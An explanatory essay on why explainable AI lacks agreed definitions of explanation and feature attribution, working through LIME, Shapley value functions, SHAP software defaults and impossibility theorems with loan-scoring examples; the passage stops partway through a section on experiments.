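# Why explainable AI has no agreed definition of explanation or feature attribution, and what that does to measuring progress

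## What explanation methods do, and what "explanation" has been taken to mean

Explainable AI, or XAI, is machine learning research that tries to show people why a trained model produces the outputs it does. Instead of writing a neural network's rules by hand, engineers use an optimiser to adjust a very large set of numbers until the outputs fit the training data. The resulting model can be accurate without anyone being able to tell from those numbers how it works. Interest in explaining such models grew quickly in the 2010s, as people began using them in medicine, lending and the courts.

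Researchers have since produced many explanation methods but have not agreed on what those methods should compute. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, call the field "pre-paradigmatic" because its members do not agree on what an explanation is or when a model counts as interpretable. Whether this lack of agreement holds the field back depends on what exactly is missing.

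### One refused loan

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a neural network. The network is a function f that takes a list of numbers x, the input features, and returns one number, f(x), which is the estimated probability that the applicant will repay. The three features are yearly income, debt ratio (the share of income that goes on repayments) and the number of late payments on record. The bank lends if the score is 0.5 or above. An applicant with an income of 40,000, a debt ratio of 0.5 and two late payments scores 0.40, so the bank refuses. The average applicant scores 0.61.

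An explanation method is a procedure that takes the trained model, and often one input, and returns information that should help to show why the model behaves as it does. What comes back depends heavily on the kind of method:

- A **feature attribution** is a list of numbers, one for each input feature, that should give its importance for the output. Here it might be +0.02 for income, −0.09 for debt ratio and −0.14 for late payments, which together make up the gap of −0.21 between this applicant and the average one.
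- A **concept-based method** would return a number for how strongly the score responds to some property that a person has named, such as "financially overstretched", which is not itself one of the inputs.
- A **sparse autoencoder**, a small second network that learns to rewrite the first network's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, would return the handful of directions active on this application, for somebody to label.

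If the bank colours the attribution numbers, red for features that lowered the score and blue for features that raised it, the result is a heatmap. For a photograph, the input features are pixels, and the heatmap is laid over the picture. In the bank's example, the average applicant is the baseline, the reference point that represents a feature being absent. A different baseline would generally give different numbers.

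### Is the heatmap an explanation?

Philosophers call the thing that needs explaining, here the refusal, the explanandum, and whatever explains it the explanans. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in 1948 that the explanandum should follow logically from an explanans made up of general laws and particular facts. The loan heatmap probably fails that test. Its three numbers add up to the gap between this applicant's score and the average score, but only because the method divided the gap that way. They contain no general rule connecting debt or late payments to refusals, so nobody could use them to derive the decision on the next applicant.

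Few scholars still hold the deductive model as an account of everyday explanation, according to Miller's (2017) *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a long review of what philosophy and psychology offer the field. Miller treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question and holds that why-questions are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they leave the alternative (the "foil") unspoken. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door shut, but a poor one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that too. People also pick out one or two causes from many and fit their explanations to what the listener already believes.

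Miller distinguishes all this from causal attribution, which is extracting causes and displaying them. The heatmap does at most causal attribution, so for Miller it is material from which an applicant might build an explanation. Its baseline, the average customer, is an implicit foil, a point of comparison that the applicant did not choose. With that baseline, the three numbers are an answer to "why 0.40 rather than 0.61?", but the applicant more likely wants to know why the bank refused rather than approved, or why it lent to a neighbour on the same income.

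Two early statements from within machine learning were more permissive. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that interpretability had "no formal technical meaning" and sorted its uses into transparency, where a person can understand how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which may convey something useful without revealing the mechanism. Lipton counted saliency maps, the image version of the heatmap, as post-hoc explanations, so the loan heatmap qualifies as an explanation in that weaker sense. Lipton also asked how anyone could prove such an explanation correct and "not merely appeasing", and left the question open.

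Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, but said that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". They wrote that much evaluation at the time relied on "you'll know it when you see it". They wanted to test explanations with experiments instead, such as one in which people see an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output. On this approach, nobody can judge the heatmap until someone runs the study, and the results might well differ between loan officers and applicants.

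The ISO/IEC standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines explainability as the property of expressing the important factors behind a system's results in a way that humans can understand, according to *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems*, by the telecoms company Orange. A heatmap meets this definition almost automatically, because it lists factors and gives the importance of each. But the meaning of "important" is disputed, and the definition doesn't specify how to measure it. Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO, uses a looser definition still. Its *What goes into an explanation?* adopts a dictionary definition and then lists six types of explanation. A heatmap could serve mainly as one of these, the "rationale" type.

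The strictest definition, and one of the newest, comes from *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026). After comparing four earlier definitions, the paper first defines an explanation as information that contributes to someone's understanding of what is being explained, in a given context and for a given goal. It then adds that the information must be "provably correct" and must contribute "measurably". The loan heatmap currently meets neither condition. A user study could measure its contribution to understanding, but proving that −0.14 is correct is harder, because that requires first stating what the number for late payments should be. The case for the stricter definition is fairly weak. It relies on two invented traffic scenarios and the reasonable idea that nobody wants explanations based on false information.

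Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, had already argued nearly the opposite, that an explanation succeeds if it leaves the person with a picture of the system that further observations do not contradict. Correctness can help, but they do not require it, partly because explanations between humans rarely come with a guarantee of correctness either. Suppose the applicant reads the heatmap, blames the debt, pays some of it off and gets the loan a year later. The explanation has succeeded so far because nothing has contradicted the applicant's picture, even if the score actually changed because two old late payments dropped off the record.

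These verdicts rest on two different relations. One is between the explanation and the model, and is usually called faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model does. The other is between the explanation and a person. A heatmap can do well on either and badly on the other, and simplifying it for the reader may make it less accurate. Only the whole model would be a completely faithful explanation, so every usable explanation leaves something out, and a definition would have to specify which omissions are acceptable.

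### Three levels of missing definition

Agreeing on what "explanation" means would not be enough. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) found formal definitions of explainability objectives in only 11% of the conference papers they surveyed, and they describe definitions as missing at three levels.

Explanation is underspecified at three levels. The top level is explanation itself, meaning what kind of information qualifies and how that depends on the user and the purpose. The middle level is the types of explanation. Feature attribution has no gold-standard definition, and "concept" is underspecified in the same way. The bottom level is the free parameters, the settings a user must choose before a method will run. Many of these have no stated meaning, so a user has no principled way to choose them. A sparse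 autoencoder, for example, needs a level of sparsity and an architecture, and nobody has formally specified how those choices affect what the result explains.

The loan example shows why the levels need separate treatment. Even if everyone accepted the ISO/IEC wording, the bank would still have to decide what makes a factor important. If everyone then agreed that importance means how steeply the score changes as the feature changes, the bank would still have to decide how large a change to consider. Moshkovitz and colleagues do not require a mathematical answer at every level. Where human judgement is involved, they accept a verbal statement that specifies what is being explained and to whom.

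### A quantity and a way of estimating it

The lower two levels lack a target quantity, which is something a method is supposed to compute that can be defined without referring to the method. For example, the share of voters who favour a candidate is a target quantity, and a poll of a thousand people is a procedure for estimating it. The poll can be wrong because the share exists whether or not anyone runs the poll.

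It is tempting to think that the trouble with attribution is only that neural networks are opaque. A model with nothing to hide shows otherwise. Replace the bank's network with a formula that happens to give our applicant the same score:

score = 0.9 − 0.6 × (debt ratio) − 0.1 × (late payments)

With a debt ratio of 0.5 and two late payments, this comes to 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.40. Which feature mattered more? There are at least three natural ways to answer:

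| What "importance" means | Debt ratio | Late payments |
|---|---|---|
| Change in score per unit of the feature | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Points taken off this applicant's score | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Points lost relative to an average applicant (debt ratio 0.4, late payments 0.5) | 0.06 | 0.15 |

Debt matters more on the first two readings, and late payments matter more on the third. The arithmetic is correct in every row, and the entire model is visible. Researchers often test explanation methods against ground truth, meaning a correct explanation they know because they built the model or the data. But in this example, knowing everything about the model is not enough to determine the correct explanation until someone chooses a reading.

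Bordt and colleagues argue that an explanation method is a statistic of a function: it maps something complicated to a few numbers, much as an average does with a list of incomes. Such a statistic has an "interpretation" only if it captures some intuitive idea and the link between the two is clear. One way to argue for that link is to show that different attempts to formalise the idea lead to the same result. In the 1930s, several mathematicians proposed very different definitions of what it means for a problem to be computable. The definitions turned out to be equivalent, which is good evidence that they all captured the same idea. Attribution methods have not converged in this way. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below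 0.5, where 1 would mean that both put the features in the same order. Bordt and colleagues conclude that the methods cannot all be formalising one concept. Sarpong and Commey argue that the question of which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually ill-posed.

### LIME and the size of a neighbourhood

One of the best-known attribution methods makes the problem concrete. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, in *Why Should I Trust You?* The idea is that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still be simple close to one input. LIME works in four steps:

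1. Make many altered copies of the input. For a text this means deleting words at random; for an image, greying out patches.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the outputs.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two and σ is a number the user sets.
4. Fit a simple linear model g to the recorded outputs by minimising the weighted sum of (f − g)², with a cap on how many features g may use.

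The coefficients of g are the explanation. The setting σ, the kernel width, decides how far the "neighbourhood" of the input extends.

Changing σ can reverse whether a LIME heatmap shows income counting for or against the applicant. For example, the bank's network might have a small dip around our applicant, giving 0.44 at an income of 35,000, 0.40 at 40,000 and 0.36 at 45,000, even though the score rises over a longer range, from 0.20 at 20,000 to 0.70 at 60,000. A version of LIME that varies only income, instead of deleting it, fits a weighted line to these five points. With σ at 5,000, the two distant points carry almost no weight, and each extra 1,000 of income lowers the fitted score by 0.008. With σ at 20,000, the distant points dominate the fit, and each extra 1,000 raises the fitted score by just under 0.010.

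Each line is the best fit under its own weights, so neither is a mistake. Moshkovitz and colleagues use LIME's neighbourhood as their example of a free parameter without a stated meaning, and in practice the missing meaning leaves no basis for calling either line wrong. If "the importance of income" means whatever LIME returns at the chosen σ, then LIME's answer is correct by definition.

LIME can still go wrong. It works from a random sample, so two runs can differ, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that the procedure has uncertainty users should not overlook. The linear model may also fit badly within its own neighbourhood, and Ribeiro and colleagues proposed measuring the fit and reporting it to the user. These checks can show that the line is noisy or fits poorly, but not that σ should have been 5,000, because they only compare LIME with its own specification.

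LIME can be useful even without an agreed definition of explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that told Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy, and found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", a leftover from message headers. LIME provided the lead, and a simple, clearly defined count confirmed the problem. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

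The user's question can also determine how large the neighbourhood should be. If the applicant asks how the score would respond to a pay rise of up to 5,000, the question sets how far to look. The same applies to other methods. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in which LIME and seven other prominent attribution methods approximate the model near an input, and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they score the fit. Knowing which neighbourhood a question calls for would therefore greatly narrow the choice among the eight.

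### What it would take to measure progress

The bank can tell whether this year's network predicts repayment better than last year's by measuring the share of past applicants whose outcomes each network gets right. It tests the new network on applicants not used in training, so the network can fail. Other researchers who use the same applicants can compare their results with the bank's. Deep learning advanced for years through such tests with little theory behind it, which is why some people expect explainable AI to sort out its foundations later. Moshkovitz and colleagues think the analogy with deep learning fails, because explanation research has no equally clear empirical signal to guide it.

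*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concentrates on research practice and leaves aims and definitions largely to Lipton and to Doshi-Velez and Kim. Stricter practice surely helps, but a claim has to be definite before an experiment can refute it. Bordt and colleagues make a similar complaint about benchmarks, the shared test sets on which researchers rank methods. Statisticians would not compare the mean and the median on a collection of sample distributions to find out which is the better summary, because they know that the two answer different questions and which question each one answers.

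Some tests need only a modest definition of feature attribution, such as the rule that a feature the model never uses should score zero. If a loan model ignores income, any other score for income is an error. A method can fail this test, and other researchers can repeat it. But the rule doesn't determine whether debt or late payments mattered more, so each research group still has to choose its own standard for that comparison. When two papers each report a gain in "faithfulness" but mean different things by it, their results don't show which method is better.

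## Shapley values: one formula, several answers

LIME leaves the size of the neighbourhood to the user. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), introduced a year after LIME, seemed to remove this kind of freedom. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) supported it with a theorem that only one way of dividing a prediction among its features has a short list of desirable properties. If the theorem settled how to divide a prediction, feature attribution would have its target quantity.

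### Sharing out a day's pay

The theorem comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how people who earn something together should divide it. Suppose decorator A would earn 100 a day alone, decorator B would earn 60, and together they would earn 200. Now suppose they join the job one at a time and each gets what they add to the total. If A joins first, each gets 100. If B joins first, B gets 60 and A gets 140. Shapley's solution averages over the two orders, which gives A 120 and B 80.

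For n players, write v(S) for what a group S earns by itself. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i. The second bracket is what i adds by joining S. The first is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Shapley proved that only his formula satisfies all four of these axioms. Efficiency, or completeness, requires the scores to add up to v(everyone) minus v(nobody). Symmetry gives equal scores to two players who add the same amount to every group. The dummy axiom gives zero to a player who adds nothing to any group. Linearity requires each player's score in a combination of two games to be the sum of their scores in the separate games.

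In feature attribution, the features are the players and the model's output replaces the pay. Efficiency is why the three numbers in the bank's heatmap could add up to −0.21, the gap between the applicant and the average. Lundberg and Lee also showed how to get Shapley values from LIME's regression. An altered copy that keeps k of the n features must have the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)], where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k features from n. These weights don't depend on σ, so it no longer has to be chosen.

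Lundberg and Lee's version of the theorem omits symmetry, which they claimed was redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) gave a counterexample in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. If a model multiplies three inputs, each equal to 1, and the inputs are always credited in the same fixed order, the last one gets all the credit, yet the three properties that Lundberg and Lee listed still hold. Restoring symmetry repairs the theorem. Choosing v is the larger difficulty.

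### What a model is worth with inputs missing

Somebody could look up what a decorator earns alone, but the bank's network has no output for "income alone", because it needs all three numbers to return a score. Somebody has to supply a rule, called the value function, that sets the output's worth when only some features are known. Lundberg and Lee state this condition in their theorem: the solution is unique "for a given simplified input mapping", meaning once the treatment of missing features is fixed.

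Three rules have dominated the literature. In each, x is the input to explain and S is the set of known features.

- **Conditional expectation:** v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Average the output over the cases in the data that share x's values on the known features.
- **Single baseline:** v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest). Keep x's values for the known features and take the others from one reference input b.
- **Random baseline:** average the single-baseline rule over many reference inputs drawn from the data. Most later work calls this the marginal or interventional value function.

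The conditional and marginal rules agree when the features are statistically independent, but income and debt ratio in a bank's data are not, since people on low incomes tend to have higher debt ratios.

### Two inputs, worked through

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use a model small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and these outputs:

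f(1,0) = 1, f(1,1) = 1, f(0,1) = 3/2, f(0,0) = −1/2

The task is to explain the output of 1 at (1,1). Suppose first that all four input combinations are equally likely. The expected output is 3/4 when neither input is known, 1 when only input 1 is known to be 1, 5/4 (the average of 3/2 and 1) when only input 2 is known to be 1, and 1 when both are known to be 1.

If input 1 comes first, it raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, a gain of 1/4. If it comes second, it lowers the expected output from 5/4 to 1, a loss of 1/4. Its Shapley value is the average of these two changes, 0. Input 2 adds 1/2 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1/4.

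But whenever input 1 is 1, the output is 1, regardless of input 2. Input 1 still scores zero, and all the credit goes to input 2, which makes no difference here.

With a single baseline, the same formula gives other answers:

| Value function | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation over uniform inputs | 0 | 1/4 |
| Baseline (0,0) | 1/2 | 1 |
| Baseline (0,1) | −1/2 | 0 |
| Baseline (1,0) | 0 | 0 |

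For baseline (0,0), the calculation starts at −1/2. Input 1 adds 3/2 if it comes first and −1/2 if it comes second, for an average of 1/2. Every row satisfies efficiency because each pair of scores adds up to 1 minus that row's starting point. Averaging the scores over all four baselines (the fourth, (1,1), gives two zeros) gives (0, 1/4) again, as it should when the inputs are independent.

Létoffé and colleagues call the first row misleading and propose corrected scores based on which sets of features are enough to determine the output. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) judges the baseline value function inadequate too. Whether the zero is an error depends on how one reads it. It is correct as the average change in expected output when input 1 becomes known, though it conceals two opposite effects that cancel. But it is wrong as a measure of whether input 1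 matters to this output, since switching input 1 to 0 would change the output to 3/2. A user who sees "importance: 0" will probably take it to mean that input 1 doesn't matter.

The conditional and marginal rules can give different scores when inputs are correlated. If the model stays the same but the two inputs always match in the data, with half the cases at (0,0) and half at (1,1), the expected output with nothing known becomes 1/4. Knowing either input reveals the other, so whichever comes first gets credit for the whole gain of 3/4. Averaging over the two orders gives each input a conditional score of 3/8, making them equally important. The marginal rule averages the scores for the baselines (0,0) and (1,1), which gives 1/4 for input 1 and 1/2 for input 2, making input 2 twice as important.

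### Scores for inputs that the model never reads

In a paper that first appeared in 2019, Sundararajan and Najmi reviewed the published ways of applying Shapley's formula to models and concluded that their variety made the uniqueness result "meaningless". Their best-known example is a model that returns y² and ignores its other input, x. In the data, (x, y) is nearly always (1,1) or (1,2), equally often, and very rarely (5,5). At (5,5) the output is 25, against an average of about 2.5. Because x is 5 only when y is 5, knowing that x is 5 is enough to predict the output. Under the conditional rule, whichever input comes first therefore gets credit for the whole gap of 22.5, and averaging over the two orders gives x the same score as y, 11.25, even though the model never uses x.

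The effect also appeared in real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. They used Lasso, a training method that sets many weights to exactly zero, and it kept only three of the ten inputs: body mass index (BMI), blood pressure and one blood measurement. The other seven don't affect the model's predictions, yet they received non-zero conditional scores. Their single-baseline scores were all zero.

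Part of this is an estimation problem. Sundararajan and Najmi computed conditional expectations from the raw rows of the data. When every one of a patient's measurements is unique, any one of them identifies the patient, so all ten features get the same score. Counting near matches as matches helps, but requires a threshold for how near they must be. They tried 0.1 and 0.2 of a standard deviation, got different scores, and found no principled way to choose between them, which is the same problem as choosing σ in LIME.

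Better estimates wouldn't solve the rest of the problem. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example where the scores can be calculated exactly. The model returns x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁. Although the model doesn't use x₂, its conditional score at (1,1) is 1/4, the same as x₁'s.

A nonzero attribution to x₂ doesn't violate the dummy axiom, which assigns zero to a player who adds nothing to the value function v. Under the conditional rule, learning x₂ changes the expected output, so x₂ is not a dummy in v, even though the model ignores it. Shapley's theorem still holds, but its guarantees apply to v, which the user may never have thought about.

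Sundararajan and Najmi preferred the single baseline because they could prove that it gives the only method satisfying a set of axioms about the model itself. Their proof needs two axioms beyond Shapley's. Scores must not depend on a feature's units, and if the output never falls as a feature rises, a higher value of that feature must not lower its score. They also saw a practical advantage in being able to choose the baseline. To explain a refused loan, one can use a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that age scores zero and the whole score is divided among features the applicant could change.

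Even a fixed baseline leaves a choice of method. Integrated gradients, an attribution method for neural networks and other smooth models, moves in a straight line from the baseline b to the input x and adds up each feature's slope along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( b + α(x − b) ) dα

Integrated gradients has its own uniqueness theorem, which replaces the second added axiom with one about proportionality. If the model depends only on the sum of its inputs and the baseline is zero, the scores must be proportional to the inputs. For the model (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5,1), with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients divides the output of 216 into 180 and 36, a ratio of five to one. The Shapley formula gives 170 and 46. Sundararajan and Najmi found the first split "a bit more principled", but each method has a proof that it is the only one satisfying its own axioms.

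### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues argue on causal grounds that giving credit to an unused input is a defect. They distinguish an applicant's real income from the number that the bank types into its program. Changing the typed number doesn't change the applicant's real debts, so to find out what the number contributes, one should set it and let the other inputs vary as they normally do. This is the marginal rule. It doesn't require knowing how income and debt affect each other in the world, because the only causes in question are the program's inputs. On this view, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the wrong rule but computed the right one when they approximated it, and researchers who tried to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates made it worse.

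The marginal and conditional rules give different attributions for the transparent loan formula from earlier. For a linear model, a feature's marginal score is its weight times its distance from the average, so debt ratio scores −0.06, and income, which the formula doesn't contain, scores 0. Now suppose that in the bank's data, income and debt ratio determine each other exactly and late payments are independent of both. The conditional rule then splits the −0.06 equally between them, and the applicant is told that income subtracted 0.03 points.

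Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that a score for a feature the model doesn't use can be useful. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, using a health survey of 25,535 people. BMI was not an input, but when they included it among the features to explain, it received a conditional score because it correlates with the features the model does use. Sundararajan and Najmi had warned that such a score could lead a fairness auditor to believe that a model uses a feature it ignores. Chen and colleagues suggest that the score might help the same auditor check whether a model depends on a forbidden feature through its correlates. They concede that ordinary correlation analysis can also find these correlates.

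In general, they argue that the choice should depend on the application, and they offer two experiments in support. The first used a logistic regression that predicts loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by score and set them to the average one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear model the marginal score is exactly the change that comes from setting a feature to its average, so no other ranking could have lowered the predicted risk faster.

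In a second, fairer experiment, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity in leukaemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated a drug response that depended only on those 40. They then trained a Lasso model and found more of the true genes with conditional scores than with marginal ones. Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and discard the others, and conditional scores give some credit to the discarded genes. But Elastic Net, another training method, already spreads its weights across correlated genes, so marginal scores for that model also spread the credit. The advantage of conditional scores may therefore partly reflect the choice of Lasso. Conditional scores also still describe the model's output, so they reveal the biology only as far as the model has learned it.

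The marginal rule has its own serious weakness, because it runs the model on inputs that never occur. In the two-input example with matching inputs, the marginal scores of 1/4 and 1/2 depend on the outputs at (1,0) and (0,1), where the inputs don't match. If the output at (0,1) rises from 3/2 to 9/2, the marginal scores become −1/2 and 5/4. Both conditional scores stay at 3/8, and every prediction the model will make in practice stays the same.

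A dishonest company can exploit this. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes earlier work in which Slack and colleagues took models that relied solely on a sensitive feature, such as racial background, and changed their behaviour only on unrealistic inputs. The sensitive feature's score disappeared, but the decisions on real people stayed biased.

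Several researchers have tried to combine the strengths of both rules. In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) multiply the model's output by the probability density of the input, so that unrealistic inputs hardly count. They prove that this is the only rule that satisfies their axioms. Taufiq and colleagues object that it explains the product of model and density, which can be a very different function from the model. For example, if the two inputs are independent standard normal variables and the model is exp(x₁²/2), the density contains the factor exp(−x₁²/2), which cancels the model exactly. The feature x₁ then scores zero everywhere, even though the model depends only on x₁. Taufiq and colleagues propose keeping the marginal rule but averaging only over inputs in the region where data lie. *Causal Shapley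 Values* (2020) instead counts the effects that features have on each other in the world, such as a pay rise that lowers a debt ratio. The dispute, which began with a uniqueness theorem, has so far produced at least six value functions.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) takes this as a reason to avoid Shapley values outside narrow settings where their meaning is clear. Chen and colleagues replied that each rule answers a legitimate question, and that view has held up better. According to *DynSHAP* (2026), the marginal rule addresses what the model would predict if somebody intervened on a feature, and the conditional rule addresses what it would predict for a realistic case with that feature value. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) calls the choice "not a settled matter" and recommends the conditional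 rule for identifying which features carry information about the prediction. Conditional and marginal scores can therefore differ without either being wrong, as long as people know which one they have.

### Which question the software answers

Lundberg and Lee's paper defines SHAP values by the conditional rule. Because the conditional expectation is hard to compute, the paper then replaces it with a marginal one, assuming that features are independent. The most common programs inherited this substitution. KernelSHAP (for any model) and TreeSHAP (for models built from decision trees) typically compute marginal scores, according to *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025).

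Two analysts can run the open-source package SHAP with its default settings on the same tree model and the same applicant and get different quantities, both labeled "SHAP value", because only one of them supplied an optional background dataset. According to the package's documentation, the default setting for tree models is "auto", which computes marginal scores if there is a background dataset. Otherwise, it uses a path-dependent method, which accounts for missing features using the number of training examples that went down each branch of the trees. Until version 0.47, the default was the marginal rule. Another package, shapiq, uses the path-dependent method by default.

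It isn't obvious what the path-dependent method computes, either. Sundararajan and Najmi could not tell from the published description what it assumes about the data and had to email Lundberg, who told them that the assumed distribution was the one "generated by the tree". Developers have had the same trouble. One asked on GitHub how the tree method's marginal setting worked and was referred to a paper that was not yet out.

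This evidence about users is indirect, but if specialists are confused, a loan officer has little chance. Four papers from 2026 disagree about basic facts:

- *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the marginal rule as dominant over the original, conditional one.
- *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional rule as the standard.
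- *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the marginal rule the most common and cites Lundberg and Lee for it, although their definition is the conditional one.
- *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) sorts earlier authors into the two camps, and places Sundararajan and Najmi on the opposite side from where Chen and colleagues had put them.

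So the defence that each value function answers its own question holds in principle, but it often fails in practice because people don't choose the question. Sarpong and Commey say the value function is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting it and a study's other assumptions. This is a modest remedy, but it would let readers check a SHAP value against a stated definition.

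Because each variant of the Shapley value has a precise formula, Marzouk and colleagues could prove theorems about how hard each one is to compute. For decision trees, tree ensembles that predict a number, and linear regression, with the data themselves as the distribution, a computer can find single-baseline and marginal scores in polynomial time, which grows manageably with the size of the problem. Conditional scores for the same models are NP-hard, so no known algorithm can compute them exactly in polynomial time in every case. For neural networks, they proved hardness results even for single-baseline scores. The marginal rule may be so common in software as much because it is easier to compute as because of any argument about causes.

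The conditional rule is also difficult to apply because nobody knows the true conditional distribution. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* tries to estimate the scores with large networks pre-trained on tables of data. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* notes that two existing packages compute conditional importances without confidence intervals of proven coverage, and develops the statistics to supply them.

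### Who counts as a player

Choosing a value function still doesn't determine the game, because someone must also define the players and the values they can take. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested how much this matters on US census data from Virginia by changing only how they represented a person's age or race, while keeping the trained model and the explainer fixed.

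For one person whom the model had classed as a low earner, age was the most important feature when entered as a plain number. Dividing ages into twelve equal ranges and replacing each age with the median of its range moved age down to fifth place. Across the experiments, age moved by as many as 20 positions, and when it had ranked first, it frequently dropped by three to five. Merging White and Black people, or White and Asian people, into a single category could reduce the importance of race to almost nothing.

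Their invented example of Ann, a 30-year-old whom a lender turns down, shows why. Few people in the lender's data are as young as 30, so being 30 sets her apart and gets a large score. Most are under 50, so being "under 50" barely sets her apart and gets a small score. Both scores can be correct Shapley values. Grouping ages into ranges is routine data preparation, and a lender worried about an age-discrimination claim could pick the grouping that makes age look least important.

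## What axioms leave undecided: the impossibility theorems

Axioms restrict how attribution scores may behave, but they don't define what the scores measure. Completeness, for example, requires the bank's three numbers to add up to −0.21, but infinitely many other sets of three numbers do too. Researchers who argue from axioms hope that only one method will satisfy enough reasonable rules, so that nobody has to state a target quantity first. Even if that worked, the applicant would still need to know what an attribution of −0.09 for debt ratio implies, such as whether paying off some debt would raise their score.

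*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) treats such questions as hypothesis tests. A user must decide from the attribution alone between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near the input. For example, someone looking for a way to change a decision needs to know whether the output rises or falls with the feature, while someone checking whether an image classifier relies on a watermark needs to know whether the output varies with the feature or stays flat.

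### One score for three different models

Suppose a model has a single input, and we want to explain its output at x = 1 relative to a baseline of x = 0. Completeness requires the input's only score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. That difference is 1 for each of the following three models, but they behave differently near x = 1. The model f(x) = x rises steadily, g rises from 0 to 2 by x = 0.5 and then falls to 1 at x = 1, and h rises from 0 to 1 by x = 0.5 and then stays there.

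| Model | Behaviour near x = 1 | Score with baseline 0 | Score with baseline 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | rising | 1 | 0.1 |
| g | falling | 1 | −0.2 |
| h | flat | 1 | 0 |

With a baseline of 0, every complete method, including SHAP and integrated gradients, gives all three models a score of 1. Someone who takes a positive score to mean that raising the feature raises the output is right about f but wrong about g. More generally, a user who sees a score of 1 and answers "falling" with probability p is right about g with probability p and about f with probability 1 − p. These probabilities always add up to 1, so no way of interpreting the score is more accurate than a coin toss on average across f and g.

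The general theorem has the same form. Call the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true the specificity, and the probability of rejecting it when it is false the sensitivity, each guaranteed across all the models in the class. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any complete and linear method, and any rule for turning its scores into a decision,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

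so no such method can guarantee better results than guessing. Linearity matters when there are several inputs, because completeness then fixes only the total. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, linearity ties each input's score to its own function, and the one-input argument applies to each of them.

The theorem relies on two assumptions. First, the class of models must be rich enough to include functions made of straight pieces, such as g. Neural networks built from ReLU units, which return max(0, z) for an input z, meet this condition because g equals 4x − 6 × max(0, x − 0.5). Second, the baseline must lie away from the input, leaving room for the model's slope to change between the baseline and the region the user is asking about. With a baseline of 0.9, shown in the last column of the table, the same complete methods give the right sign for f and g and zero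 for h, although their results could still mislead the user if a model's slope changes between 0.9 and 1.

### Trained networks and direct queries

A worst-case theorem may have little bearing on the models people train, because training might favour functions without such detours. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on real data. They repeatedly trained a neural network to high accuracy, each time computing SHAP and integrated-gradients scores for various features. They then compared the decisions a user would make from those scores with the network's actual behaviour.

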